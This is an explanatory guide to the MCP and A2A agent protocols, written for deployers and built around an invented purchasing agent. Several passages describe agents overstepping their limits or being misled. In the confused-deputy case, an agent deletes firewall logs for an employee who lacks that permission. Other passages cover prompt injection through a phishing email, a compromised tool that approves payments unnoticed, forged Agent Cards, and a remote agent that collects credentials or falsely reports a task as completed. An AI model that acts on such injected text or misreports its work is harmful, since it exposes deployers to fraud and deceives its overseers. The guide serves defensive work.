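# AI agent protocols and how deployers should manage agents that act across tools and services

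## What AI agents, agent protocols and deployers are

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions toward a goal by using tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching mail or issuing a payment. With a mail tool, for example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot without tools could only draft. Agents connect to their tools and to one another through agent protocols, which are shared message formats and rules. The two main protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI applications use to find and call tools and read data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to find one another and delegate tasks. A deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work under its own authority, whether or not it built the agent itself.

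NIST, the US government's standards institute, said in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents already work for hours on their own, write and debug code, manage emails and calendars, and shop. It added that their usefulness in practice depends on how well they can interact with external systems and internal data. These connections also determine how much damage a mistaken or manipulated agent can do, which is why much of a deployer's work concerns them.

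### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or move money. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the manual for that company's Claude models, describes how other software supplies the missing part, in a loop:

1. The software sends the model the user's request together with a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs.
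3. The software runs the tool, for instance by querying a database.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model either requests another tool or gives a final answer, which ends the loop. A refusal or a length limit can also end it.

A model's context is the text it works from at each turn. Suppose someone asks an agent when a delivery will arrive. The model requests a mailbox search for the carrier's name, and the software runs the search and adds three message titles to the context. The model then requests the newest message, finds a date in it, and answers.

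Two features of the loop matter for control. First, the model only requests actions, so ordinary software can check each call before it runs, and refuse it or ask a person. Second, the model sees a tool's description and results but never its code, so it has no direct way to tell whether the tool matches its description.

Who can step in before a tool runs depends on where it runs. The customer's own application runs the code for most tools. Anthropic runs a few, such as web search, on its own machines, and the model may search several times before the customer's application receives anything. The application can usually read afterwards what ran, but it can't step in beforehand.

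How far an agent goes before a person looks at its work also depends on how it is configured. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, separates an agent's autonomy from its "action space", the set of actions that its tools make possible. Stein points out that the model largely determines how complex a goal an agent can pursue, while autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system. A deployer who cannot alter the model can still decide which tools the agent gets and when it must stop. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% typically allowed no more than ten steps before a human intervened.

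### Why shared protocols replaced custom connectors

Early agents reached each service through a connector written for that pairing. This works well enough for one agent and one service, but as more are added, every pairing has its own login handling, tool descriptions and edge cases, as Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) explains. Ten applications that each need ten services require up to 100 connectors. With a common protocol, each application implements the calling side once and each service implements the answering side once, which makes 20 implementations. An eleventh service adds one more instead of ten. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same calculation for five agent frameworks and 20 tools (100 connectors against 25 implementations) and compares MCP to USB, which gave computer accessories a common plug.

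By count, a protocol saves work only when some implementations are reused. One application with three services needs three custom connectors or four protocol implementations, so a firm that built everything itself would save nothing. Firms rarely build everything, though, because the makers of common services already publish their side. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary of a conference keynote, MCP co-creator David Soria Parra argued that developers adopted the protocol because writing the same integrations repeatedly was miserable, not because the protocol was exceptional. Anthropic, where MCP began, still expects mature services to offer direct connections and command-line tools alongside it.

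Agents had the same problem working with each other. Engineers in supply chains and financial services found that agents built on different frameworks could not hand work to each other without code written for each pair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation is the industry body that now hosts both MCP and A2A. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), MCP covers what an agent can do but not how agents should interact with each other. A2A covers those interactions.

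The protocol reduces the programming to twenty implementations, but these still allow 100 different connections between an application and a service, each of which gives some agent access to something. Someone still has to decide which connections should exist and with what permissions. Because a connection now takes minutes to set up, it is easier to make one without making those decisions.

### Who does what

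Five parties can be involved in a single action by an agent. The model developer trains the language model. The agent vendor builds the software around it, including the loop and the part that calls tools. A server operator runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The deployer puts the agent into use, and the end user gives it a task.

One company often holds several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind its Dots assistants and also sells the assistants, so it is both model developer and agent vendor. A bank that rents a model and builds an agent on it for its own staff is both agent vendor and deployer. If the bank also runs the server that exposes its account records, it is a server operator too. A personal assistant may have no deploying organisation, in which case the subscriber who connects a mailbox makes, probably without noticing, the choices that a company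 would leave to its security team.

Server operators are the most mixed group. Stein found that the publishers of MCP tools include agent developers such as Anthropic, software services such as Asana, established businesses such as Griffin Bank, and independent programmers. The publisher need not own the service that the tool uses. For example, an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own assistants. Public lists mark some servers as official, meaning a registered company backs them. Developers evidently prefer these servers, which account for 45 million of 78 million downloads. But they supply only about 5% of the tools Stein counted (8,469 of 177,436), so a deployer browsing a public catalogue will mostly see tools from unofficial servers.

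The vocabulary varies between fields. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, has separate advice for "developers", "vendors" and "operators". Its "operators" are deployers, not people who run MCP servers. "Deployer" also has legal meanings, which differ between statutes.

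### Tokens, scopes and two ways to misuse them

An agent that acts on someone's account needs proof that it is authorised to do so. The usual method is OAuth, a web standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. For example, to let an assistant summarise their meetings, a person logs in at the calendar provider and approves the assistant's request for access. The provider then issues an access token, a temporary credential that the assistant's software sends with each request. The token has a scope, which is the list of actions it permits. If the scope is "read my calendar" and the model tries to delete a meeting, the provider refuses, regardless of why the model tried.

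That protection depends on how narrowly the scope is set. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give two examples of scopes that are too broad. One lets a calendar bot see everybody's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and the other lets an email assistant write to any inbox. They also warn that attackers can steal tokens when organisations never change them, share one among several agents or store them badly. Some platforms now store tokens for their users. With Anthropic's hosted agents, for example, the platform keeps a user's tokens in a vault and adds the right one to each connection.

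Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. In the agencies' example, an attacker sends a phishing email with hidden instructions to a mailbox that an agent monitors, and the agent downloads malicious software. The attacker does not have to break into any system, because the loop puts the email into the same context as the user's request and the model mistakes the attacker's text for instructions. Stein notes that reading the open web or using other general-purpose tools raises the danger because the agent is more likely to encounter such text, and that tools for taking action raise it because the agent cannot act on the text without them.

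A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access to its computers so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the IT department asks the agent to apply an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, using a permission that the employee doesn't have.

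The two failures often occur together, but a deployer needs to distinguish them. In the update scenario, the request came in the ordinary way and involved no hidden text. The fault was that nothing compared the agent's permissions with those of the person asking, so even a perfect filter for hostile emails would not have helped. Likewise, an agent that checks every requester's permissions can still misread an email while working for someone who has the right ones.

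### How many agents act on real accounts

Consumer products brought AI agents to a wide public in the autumn of 2026. Dots, which work inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects. In December, Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, after launching them in September on the $100 plan, and was bringing them to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Their main rival is Meta's Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though some of them will have connected very little. Both products can reach emails, logins and calendar events (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

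Traffic over MCP has grown even faster. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that by August, tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in August alone. The foundation gave no January figure, so the number of calls can't be worked out from this multiple. Part of the rise comes from the agent loop, since one request often sets off several calls. Preparing for a meeting, for example, may mean checking a calendar, searching chat messages and emails, and opening shared documents.

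*Two Years of MCP Builders*, by MCP's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Each download is an installation, often an automatic one, so the count doesn't measure how many people use agents or what those agents do.

The best public evidence of what agents do is Stein's classification of 177,436 public MCP tools from November 2024 to February 2026. Stein had a language model sort the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent, and human checkers agreed with 81% of the labels they reviewed. Only 36% of the tools change something, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole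 computer. The figures mainly reflect programmers' use, since software tools make up about 90% of downloads, and Stein cautions that they may show what developers try out more than what companies run every day. Most of the tools that change something support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Financial transactions are a smaller but fast-growing area.

### An invented example: the purchasing agent

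In an invented example, a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The agent handles 200 orders a month, or about ten each working day. Purchasing staff give it requests, and it carries them out using 18 tools on three MCP servers. Seven of the tools can change something.

| MCP server | Who runs it | Tools that only read | Tools that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail (6 tools) | The company's mail provider | 4: search messages, read a message, open an attachment, look up a contact | 2: send a message, delete a message |
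| Contracts (8 tools) | The manufacturer | 5: search contracts, read a contract, list agreed prices, show earlier versions, check a supplier's status | 3: create an order, amend a contract, mark an order as approved |
| Payments (4 tools) | A payment company | 2: look up an invoice, check a payment | 2: issue a payment, change a supplier's bank details |

For a typical order, the manufacturer's purchasing agent reads a request from the factory floor, finds the contract for that part and asks the supplier's agent for a current price over A2A. The supplier's agent is a remote agent, meaning that someone else operates it and the purchasing agent delegates work to it. The purchasing agent then creates the order, writes to the supplier and pays the invoice when it arrives.

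The manufacturer is the deployer, and it is also a server operator because it runs the contracts server. It bought the agent from a vendor, which rents the model from a model developer. The purchasing staff are the end users. The supplier is the deployer of its own agent, and the manufacturer cannot see which model or tools that agent uses.

Each of the 18 tools is ordinary, but the combination is risky because anyone can email the company, and the agent that reads the email can also change a supplier's bank details and issue a payment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar procurement agent, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and permissions that nobody reviewed after the first day. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments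 without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out these actions. The agencies' general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a manufacturer that lets an agent issue payments has already gone beyond that advice.

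## How an agent uses tools through the Model Context Protocol

MCP began at Anthropic in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra proposed it to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released it as open-source software on 25 November 2024, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. Jaiswal (2026) writes in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP first connected one AI application, such as Claude's desktop program, to a server program on the same computer. Support for servers on the web followed in March 2025.

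In December 2025 MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so its maintainers could develop it independently of any one vendor. More than 2,500 people have contributed to it, and developers have downloaded its software development kits over five billion times. Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

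The protocol is a written specification whose versions are named by date. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that new versions will come out twice a year, on the last Tuesday of March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. In the specification, "must" marks a requirement for compliance and "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer can depart from for good reason. Many of the safeguards that matter to a deployer are only recommendations.

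### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application that a person uses or a company runs, and it contains the agent loop. Each MCP client inside the host handles the connection to one server. The client fetches the list of tools, sends tool calls to the server, and receives the results. The manufacturer's purchasing agent is a host with three clients, one each for mail, contracts and payments.

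These three servers never exchange messages. Text from an email can influence a payment only through the model's context, which the host assembles, so the host is the only place where software can check the whole chain from email to payment.

A server can offer resources and prompts as well as tools. A resource is a piece of data with an address, such as a file, which the host can read and add to the context. A prompt is a ready-written template that a user typically picks from a menu. The contracts server might offer the text of each contract as a resource and a template for comparing two suppliers as a prompt, alongside its tool for creating an order. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled" because the language model decides when to use them. All three put text from the server into the model's context, so a deployer that checks only tools for prompt injection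 will miss any in resources and prompts.

### Local servers and web servers

A host can start a server as a program on its own computer and exchange messages with it through the program's standard input and output, a method the specification calls stdio. It can also reach a server over the web through Streamable HTTP. A server reached this way runs independently, often on another company's machines, and serves many clients at one address.

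A local server is installed software. It normally runs with the permissions of the account that started it, so a badly written or malicious one may be able to read any file that the account can open. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says that a local server should take its passwords and keys from settings on the computer instead of using MCP's login rules. Its messages to the host do not cross the network, so a network gateway (a checkpoint between agents and servers that applies access rules and keeps records) cannot inspect them. A deployer controls local servers mainly as it controls other software, by deciding who may install them and which versions they may install.

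A web server gets no such access to the computer, but its operator receives everything the agent sends to the server and can change the tools without the deployer installing anything. But the deployer can route the traffic through a gateway and give the agent an access token with a narrow scope.

Some local servers also listen for web requests, so a page open in the user's browser might send them commands. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check where such requests come from and recommends that local ones accept connections only from the same computer.

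### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the factory floor needs 500 bearings and the manufacturer's purchasing agent has to find the agreed price.

1. The client sends the contracts server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns its eight tools, each with a name, a description and a formal statement of the inputs it accepts.
2. The host puts these definitions into the model's context, together with the ten tools from the other two servers and the factory's request.
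3. The model chooses the tool `list_agreed_prices` and fills in the supplier and the part number.
4. The host applies any checks that its maker built in. The client then wraps the model's choice in a `tools/call` message and sends it.
5. The server checks the token and the inputs, looks up the price and returns it.
6. The host adds the result to the context, and the model goes on to the next step, which here is creating the order.

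The message in step 4 looks like this. The headers at the top are short labels that software along the way can read, and the part in braces is the body.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer [access token]
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_agreed_prices

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
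  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_agreed_prices",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "Harlow Bearings",
      "part": "B-204"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "purchasing-agent",
        "version": "3.1"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
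    }
  }
}
```

| Part of the message | What it does |
|---|---|
| `Authorization` | Carries the token that proves what the agent may do |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Repeat the operation and the tool's name where a gateway can read them |
| `id` | Lets the client match the reply to this request |
| `arguments` | Holds the inputs that the model filled in |
| `protocolVersion` | Tells the server which version's rules apply |
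| `clientInfo` | Names the client, which supplies this name itself and could supply any other |
| `clientCapabilities` | Lists the optional features that the client supports, here none |

The model produced only the tool's name and the two arguments. Ordinary software wrote the rest of the request. A manipulated model might therefore look up the wrong supplier or pick the wrong tool, but it could not substitute a token with a wider scope. The reply contains the same `id` as the request, a marker that the result is complete, and a line of text such as "B-204: €4.10 each until 31 March 2027".

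If the part number does not exist, the server returns an error for the model to read, and the model can correct the number and try again. The log will then show a failed call followed by a successful one, which is normal. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a different kind of error, which the host may keep from the model because the model is less likely to fix it. A server can also reply that it first needs an answer from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

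### What changed on 28 July 2026

Under the version of 25 November 2025, a client had to open a session before it could send that message. It did this through an exchange called a handshake, in which both sides stated their version and abilities. The server could then issue a session number, which the client included in every later request. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate, this caused trouble for busy servers, which usually run as several identical copies. The session tied each client to the copy that had issued its number, so operators had to route every client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared memory.

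The July version has no handshake or protocol session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also describes a new `server/discover` request that lets a client ask what a server supports. Servers must answer this request, but sending it is optional.

For most deployers the change is a convenience that their suppliers enjoy. A few of its effects do reach them, though.

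**Memory between calls.** A server that needs to remember something now returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back in later calls. For example, the contracts server might return a draft order number, which the model includes when it adds a delivery date. Anyone reading the agent's records can then follow the order from call to call. The Model Context Protocol page on tools advises that a server with logins should check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. If a server has no logins, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire. Akamai, a security vendor, likewise warns server operators against trusting the state that clients send back.

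In earlier versions of the protocol, a client that lost its connection while waiting for a streamed reply could sometimes resume the reply. Now the reply is lost, and the client must send the request again with a new `id`. Repeating a price lookup does no harm, but repeating a payment request could mean paying twice if the first request went through before the connection broke. The payments server can't recognise the repeat from the new `id`, so it needs its own check, such as refusing a second payment for the same invoice.

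A gateway can now read a tool's name in a message's header, so it can allow, refuse or count calls by tool without opening the body. For example, the manufacturer's gateway could refuse every call to the tool that changes a supplier's bank details. This works only if the header and body agree. A message might otherwise name a harmless tool in the header and call a payment tool in the body, so servers that read the body must reject any mismatch. Servers can also have clients copy chosen inputs, such as a region or a whole-number amount, into headers. Any system on the route can read those values, so server developers should keep passwords and personal data out of them.

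**Stored tool lists.** The reply to `tools/list` now includes a lifetime in milliseconds. If the lifetime is 300,000, the client can reuse the list for five minutes before fetching it again. The official Python kit reuses lists this way by default, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) stresses that the lifetime is a hint. If the payment company rewrites a tool's description after two minutes, the model may use the old text for three more, unless the client has subscribed to change notices. MCP does not require anyone to review the new description before the model uses it.

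The server also marks each list as public or private. A shared gateway may store a public list and give it to any user, even if the server required a login for it. A list should be private if the server tailors it to the caller's token, for example by leaving out "amend a contract" for staff who may not amend contracts. Leaving a tool off the list does not block calls to it, so the server must still check permissions when a call arrives.

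The July version also tightened the rules on authorization.

### Extensions for screens and long jobs

An extension is an optional addition to the core protocol. If only the client or only the server supports an extension, that side must fall back to the core protocol or reject the request with an error. MCP Apps became the first official extension in January 2026. Tasks, an experimental feature in the November 2025 version, is now an extension too.

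MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive page, such as an invoice with a payment button, which the host shows inside the conversation. The host isolates the page from the rest of the application and can inspect its template before anything runs. An action on the page goes through the same consent and record-keeping steps as a direct tool call. Staff may still mistake the page for part of the assistant when the server's operator wrote it, so a deployer should find out how its host labels these pages.

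Tasks handle work that takes too long for a single reply. If the contracts server needs 20 minutes to compare two years of price lists, it can return a task number, and the client checks from time to time whether the work is finished. Jaiswal explains that a task is meant to survive a lost connection and that a server cancels a task on request only when it can, so stopping the agent may leave a task running. Clients can no longer request a list of their tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely limit the list to the right client, so whoever runs the agent should store the task numbers.

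### Deprecated features and the twelve-month rule

MCP's maintainers used to drop features without much warning. They added a way of sending several requests in one message in March 2025 and removed it three months later. Under the rule they adopted in 2026, a feature must spend at least twelve months marked as deprecated before they may remove it, counting from the release of the version that first marks it. For an active security risk that nobody can fix in place, they can shorten this to 90 days. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists what is on its way out:

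| Feature | Purpose | Replacement | Earliest removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which folders to work in | Tool inputs, resource addresses or server settings | First version on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Sampling | Lets a server use the host's language model | The server calls a model provider directly | First version on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Logging | Sends a server's log messages through MCP | Error output for local servers, or OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard | First version on or after 28 July 2027 |
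| Dynamic Client Registration | Lets a client sign itself up with a login service | A published document that describes the client | First version on or after 28 July 2027 |
| HTTP+SSE | Connects to web servers in the way MCP first used | Streamable HTTP | Three months after the rule became final |

On the new release schedule, the first four could be removed on 28 September 2027 at the earliest. The July release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives HTTP+SSE another year, but the text of the Model Context Protocol rule gives it only three months. The period is shorter because the maintainers had already deprecated HTTP+SSE in March 2025, so its users had had their twelve months. The three months ran out by the end of October 2026, so the version of 30 March 2027 could drop it. Removal still requires a decision by the maintainers, and the software kits may support a feature for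 longer than the specification does.

With the end of sampling, a server that used the host's model may now call a model provider chosen by the server's operator. That provider would then receive contract text that the deployer had meant to share with only one provider. Deployers should ask the operators of such servers what they plan to use instead of sampling.

The twelve-month rule did not apply to the largest change, which removed the handshake and sessions in one step. Deployers therefore have to check whether their older servers still work.

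### What to test when some servers are older

A client or server may support only the versions up to November 2025, only the July 2026 version, or both. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* sets out what happens when they meet:

| | Older server | New-only server | Server that supports both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older client** | Works | Fails | Works |
| **New-only client** | Fails | Works | Works |
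| **Client that supports both** | Works | Works | Works |

Supporting both old and new versions of the protocol is practical. pgEdge's *MCP Specification Compliance* describes a server that handles the new version and four older ones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the new official TypeScript development kit handles older requests automatically.

Suppose the manufacturer wrote its contracts server in 2025 and has not changed it since, and its agent vendor is about to release an update. The eight contract tools will keep working if the updated client supports both old and new servers, but the agent will lose all of them if the client supports only new ones. The failure may not be obvious, because an older server can reject the new kind of request, ignore it, or carry it out under the old rules. The manufacturer should therefore check that each tool returns the right result, as well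 as looking for error messages.

If the manufacturer updates the contracts server instead, it should test anything that relied on the session. A server that used the session to track which order a user was editing must now use a handle, and a test with two users editing orders at the same time would show whether the server confuses their orders. Software that checks for specific error codes also needs testing, because the code for a missing resource has changed.

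Gateway rules need a separate test, because older servers do not compare headers with the body. According to the Model Context Protocol page on web connections, a gateway whose rules depend on the headers should reject requests that use an older version or give none. This would cut off the manufacturer's old contracts server. The manufacturer could update the server or use a gateway that reads the body of each message.

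The manufacturer should test the payments server separately, even if the server is new. It can make a small payment in a test account, break the connection before the reply arrives, and check whether the client's retry causes a second payment.

### What MCP leaves to implementers

The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles "at the protocol level". The protocol defines the format of messages, and a well-formed request to pay an invoice looks the same whether or not a person approved it. The specification recommends that implementers build consent and authorization into their applications, control access to data, document the security implications and consider privacy.

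The July version of the specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients call their tools, and clean up the output. It only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before sending them, check results before passing them to the model, set time limits, and keep a log. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but a host that never asks anyone can still comply.

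MCP also does not verify what clients and servers tell each other about themselves. A server supplies its own name and version, and the specification advises against relying on either for security decisions. A server can also label its tools, for example as read-only, but clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. Tool names need not be unique across servers. If the mail server and the contracts server both offer a tool called `search`, the host has to distinguish them, and it should not rely on the servers' own names because those may also be the same.

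The maintainers are working on some of the gaps. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 notes that a server may return the same output in two forms, such as plain text and structured data, with no indication of which one a client will show the model. A deployer's filter that checks only one form may therefore miss what the model receives in the other. The roadmap says that models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows, and proposes that servers reveal their tools gradually. It also describes a planned standard way for servers to recognise agents that act while no user is present.

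Until then, a deployer has to find out for itself which recommended safeguards its host includes. The manufacturer could ask its agent vendor whether the purchasing agent stops for confirmation before issuing a payment, then check by giving the agent an invoice in a test account.

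## How agents work with other agents: A2A and the other protocols

The manufacturer's purchasing agent can look up an agreed price through MCP, because the manufacturer runs the contracts server. If no contract covers a part, the agent has to get a price from the supplier. Harlow Bearings, the supplier in the example, has its own agent for these requests, which may ask about quantities, suggest another part or take a day to answer. A2A sets the rules for this kind of exchange between agents.

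In A2A, the agent that requests work is the client, and the agent that does the work is the server, or remote agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card describes a remote agent, and a task is a piece of work with its own ID and state. A message is one turn in the conversation, and an artifact is what the task produces, such as a written quote.

### A request for a price, step by step

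The purchasing agent's software first fetches Harlow's Agent Card. The card sits at a fixed address on the supplier's web domain, ending in `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, though the software can also take it from a catalogue or from the deployer's settings. A shortened card might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Harlow Bearings Sales Agent",
  "version": "2.4.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
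      "url": "https://agents.harlow.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "quote",
      "name": "Price quotes",
      "description": "Quotes prices and delivery dates for bearings."
    }
  ],
  "signatures": [ ... ]
}
```

A2A does not define what a skill called "quote" involves. The purchasing agent's model has to judge from the description whether this agent suits the job, unless the deployer has already specified which agent handles which request.

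The software then checks the card's signature, if there is one, and the web certificate that ties the connection to Harlow's domain. A full card lists the login methods that the remote agent accepts. The software also needs a credential, which it obtains outside A2A, for example through an OAuth login that Harlow provides for customers. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the remote agent to check that credential on every request.

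The request itself is short:

```
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer [access token]

{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-201",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Price and delivery date for 500 of part B-204?" }
    ]
  }
}
```

`ROLE_USER` marks the side making the request, even though no person typed the message. If the client omits the version header, the remote agent must apply the rules of version 0.3, which dates from July 2025.

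Harlow's agent normally replies with a task, which moves through these states:

| State | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Submitted, working | Harlow's agent has the request or is busy with it |
| Input required | It has a question, such as the delivery address, and the client answers under the same task number |
| Authorisation required | It needs a credential or someone's approval before it can go on |
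| Completed | It has finished, and the quote is attached as an artifact |
| Failed, cancelled, rejected | The task has ended without a result, and trying again means starting a new one |

By default, the call stays open until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare says this default is the most likely cause when calls time out at a gateway. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply and check the task periodically, keep a stream of updates open, or give the remote agent a web address to notify. Periodic checks suit the manufacturer best if its network accepts no incoming connections.

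Under the specification, agents should deliver results as artifacts, because a client that loses its connection may miss messages. A remote agent may answer a simple question with a single message, without opening a task. The manufacturer then has no task number to look up later, so it should keep its own copy of the reply.

Resending an order needs more care than resending a request for a quote. A remote agent may use the message ID to recognise a repeated message, but A2A does not require it to. If the connection breaks just after the purchasing agent orders 500 bearings, and it sends the order again, it could end up buying 1,000. Version 1.0 added a way to list tasks, so the purchasing agent can look for the original order before resending. It can also ask the remote agent to cancel a duplicate, though the attempt may fail.

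### What a signature on an Agent Card proves

The card contains the address where the client sends its requests, so anyone who can alter or replace the card can redirect them. According to the documentation for AG2, an open-source agent framework, a tampered card could also remove a login requirement or list abilities that the real agent lacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* also warns of hostile text in the card, since the client's software may put the card's descriptions into the model's context.

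Version 0.3 introduced signatures on cards, and version 1.0 specified how to make and check them. The signer leaves out the signature field, puts the rest of the card into a standard layout so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and signs the result with a private key. The client repeats the layout step and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the address, the check fails. Because the signature is part of the card, the client can also check a copy it gets from a catalogue.

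A valid signature doesn't show that Harlow issued the card unless the manufacturer has good reason to believe that the public key is Harlow's, for instance because the two companies exchanged keys when they signed their contract. A card may include a web address for fetching the key, so a forger could sign a false card with their own key and link to it, and the signature would be valid. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which is true only if the recipient has good reason to believe that the key belongs to the supposed issuer.

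Signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card. The manufacturer therefore has to ask its agent vendor whether the software verifies signatures and what it does with an unsigned card.

A valid signature shows who issued a card, not that the agent is safe or that anyone has authorised it to receive orders. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare treats choosing whom to delegate to as a separate decision, made after the signature check. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, likewise leaves it to the deployer to select trusted cards and restrict which remote agents its own agent can reach. The agent behind a card can also change without invalidating the signature, so Harlow could replace its model overnight and the same card would still pass.

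### What the deployer cannot see

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client receives a card, messages, task states and artifacts, while the agent's model, tools, memory and plans stay on Harlow's side. The protocol is designed this way so that two companies can work together without opening their systems to each other, and either can rebuild its agent without breaking the connection.

It also means that the manufacturer cannot find out through A2A which model wrote the quote, whether Harlow's agent filters hostile text, or which other agents received the request. The remote agent reports the state of its own tasks, so Harlow's agent may mark a task as "completed" when the bearings have not shipped. Harlow's agent also decides which messages stay in the task's history.

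The manufacturer can still check whatever passes between the two agents. A request for a quote needs a part number and a quantity, but not the highest price the manufacturer would pay. When the quote arrives, ordinary software can compare it with earlier prices and check any bank details against the company's own records. The manufacturer can't tell from the exchange how long Harlow keeps the messages, so it needs a written commitment on questions like that.

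Requests for authorisation deserve particular suspicion. Harlow's agent can pause a task to ask for a credential or a person's approval, and a dishonest agent could use the same kind of request to collect passwords. The manufacturer should therefore set fixed rules for where credentials may go, rather than let the model decide. The specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, outside the conversation, because every agent in a chain could read what passes along it. Ghumare adds that pausing a task does not authorise anything, and that a credential given for one step does not automatically cover later messages.

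Developers can easily lose sight of this boundary. In Microsoft's toolkit, a remote agent looks like any other agent, so a programmer can replace a local agent with a remote one without changing the code that calls it. In Microsoft's example, which resembles the manufacturer's, a procurement agent passes purchase requests above a threshold to a compliance agent that a partner team maintains. Someone who reviewed only the procurement agent's code might not notice that these requests go to another team's systems.

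### From Google's project to a shared standard

Google released the first version of A2A in April 2025 and, as Ghumare recounts, handed the project to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. Steering meetings remain public, so deployers can follow arguments about the next breaking change.

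Version 1.0 changed the message format so much that software written for version 0.3 can't read it. The official kits also adopted the new version at different times, and the JavaScript one reached version 1.0 only on 22 July, four months after the specification. An old client gets an error from an agent that supports only the new version, so an agent with many customers may have to support both for a while.

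It is hard to tell how widely organisations use A2A. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations, while Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number at over 100 technology companies. Neither figure shows how many of these organisations run agents that exchange work through A2A. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built A2A into their cloud platforms, but that shows only that it is available, not how many customers use it.

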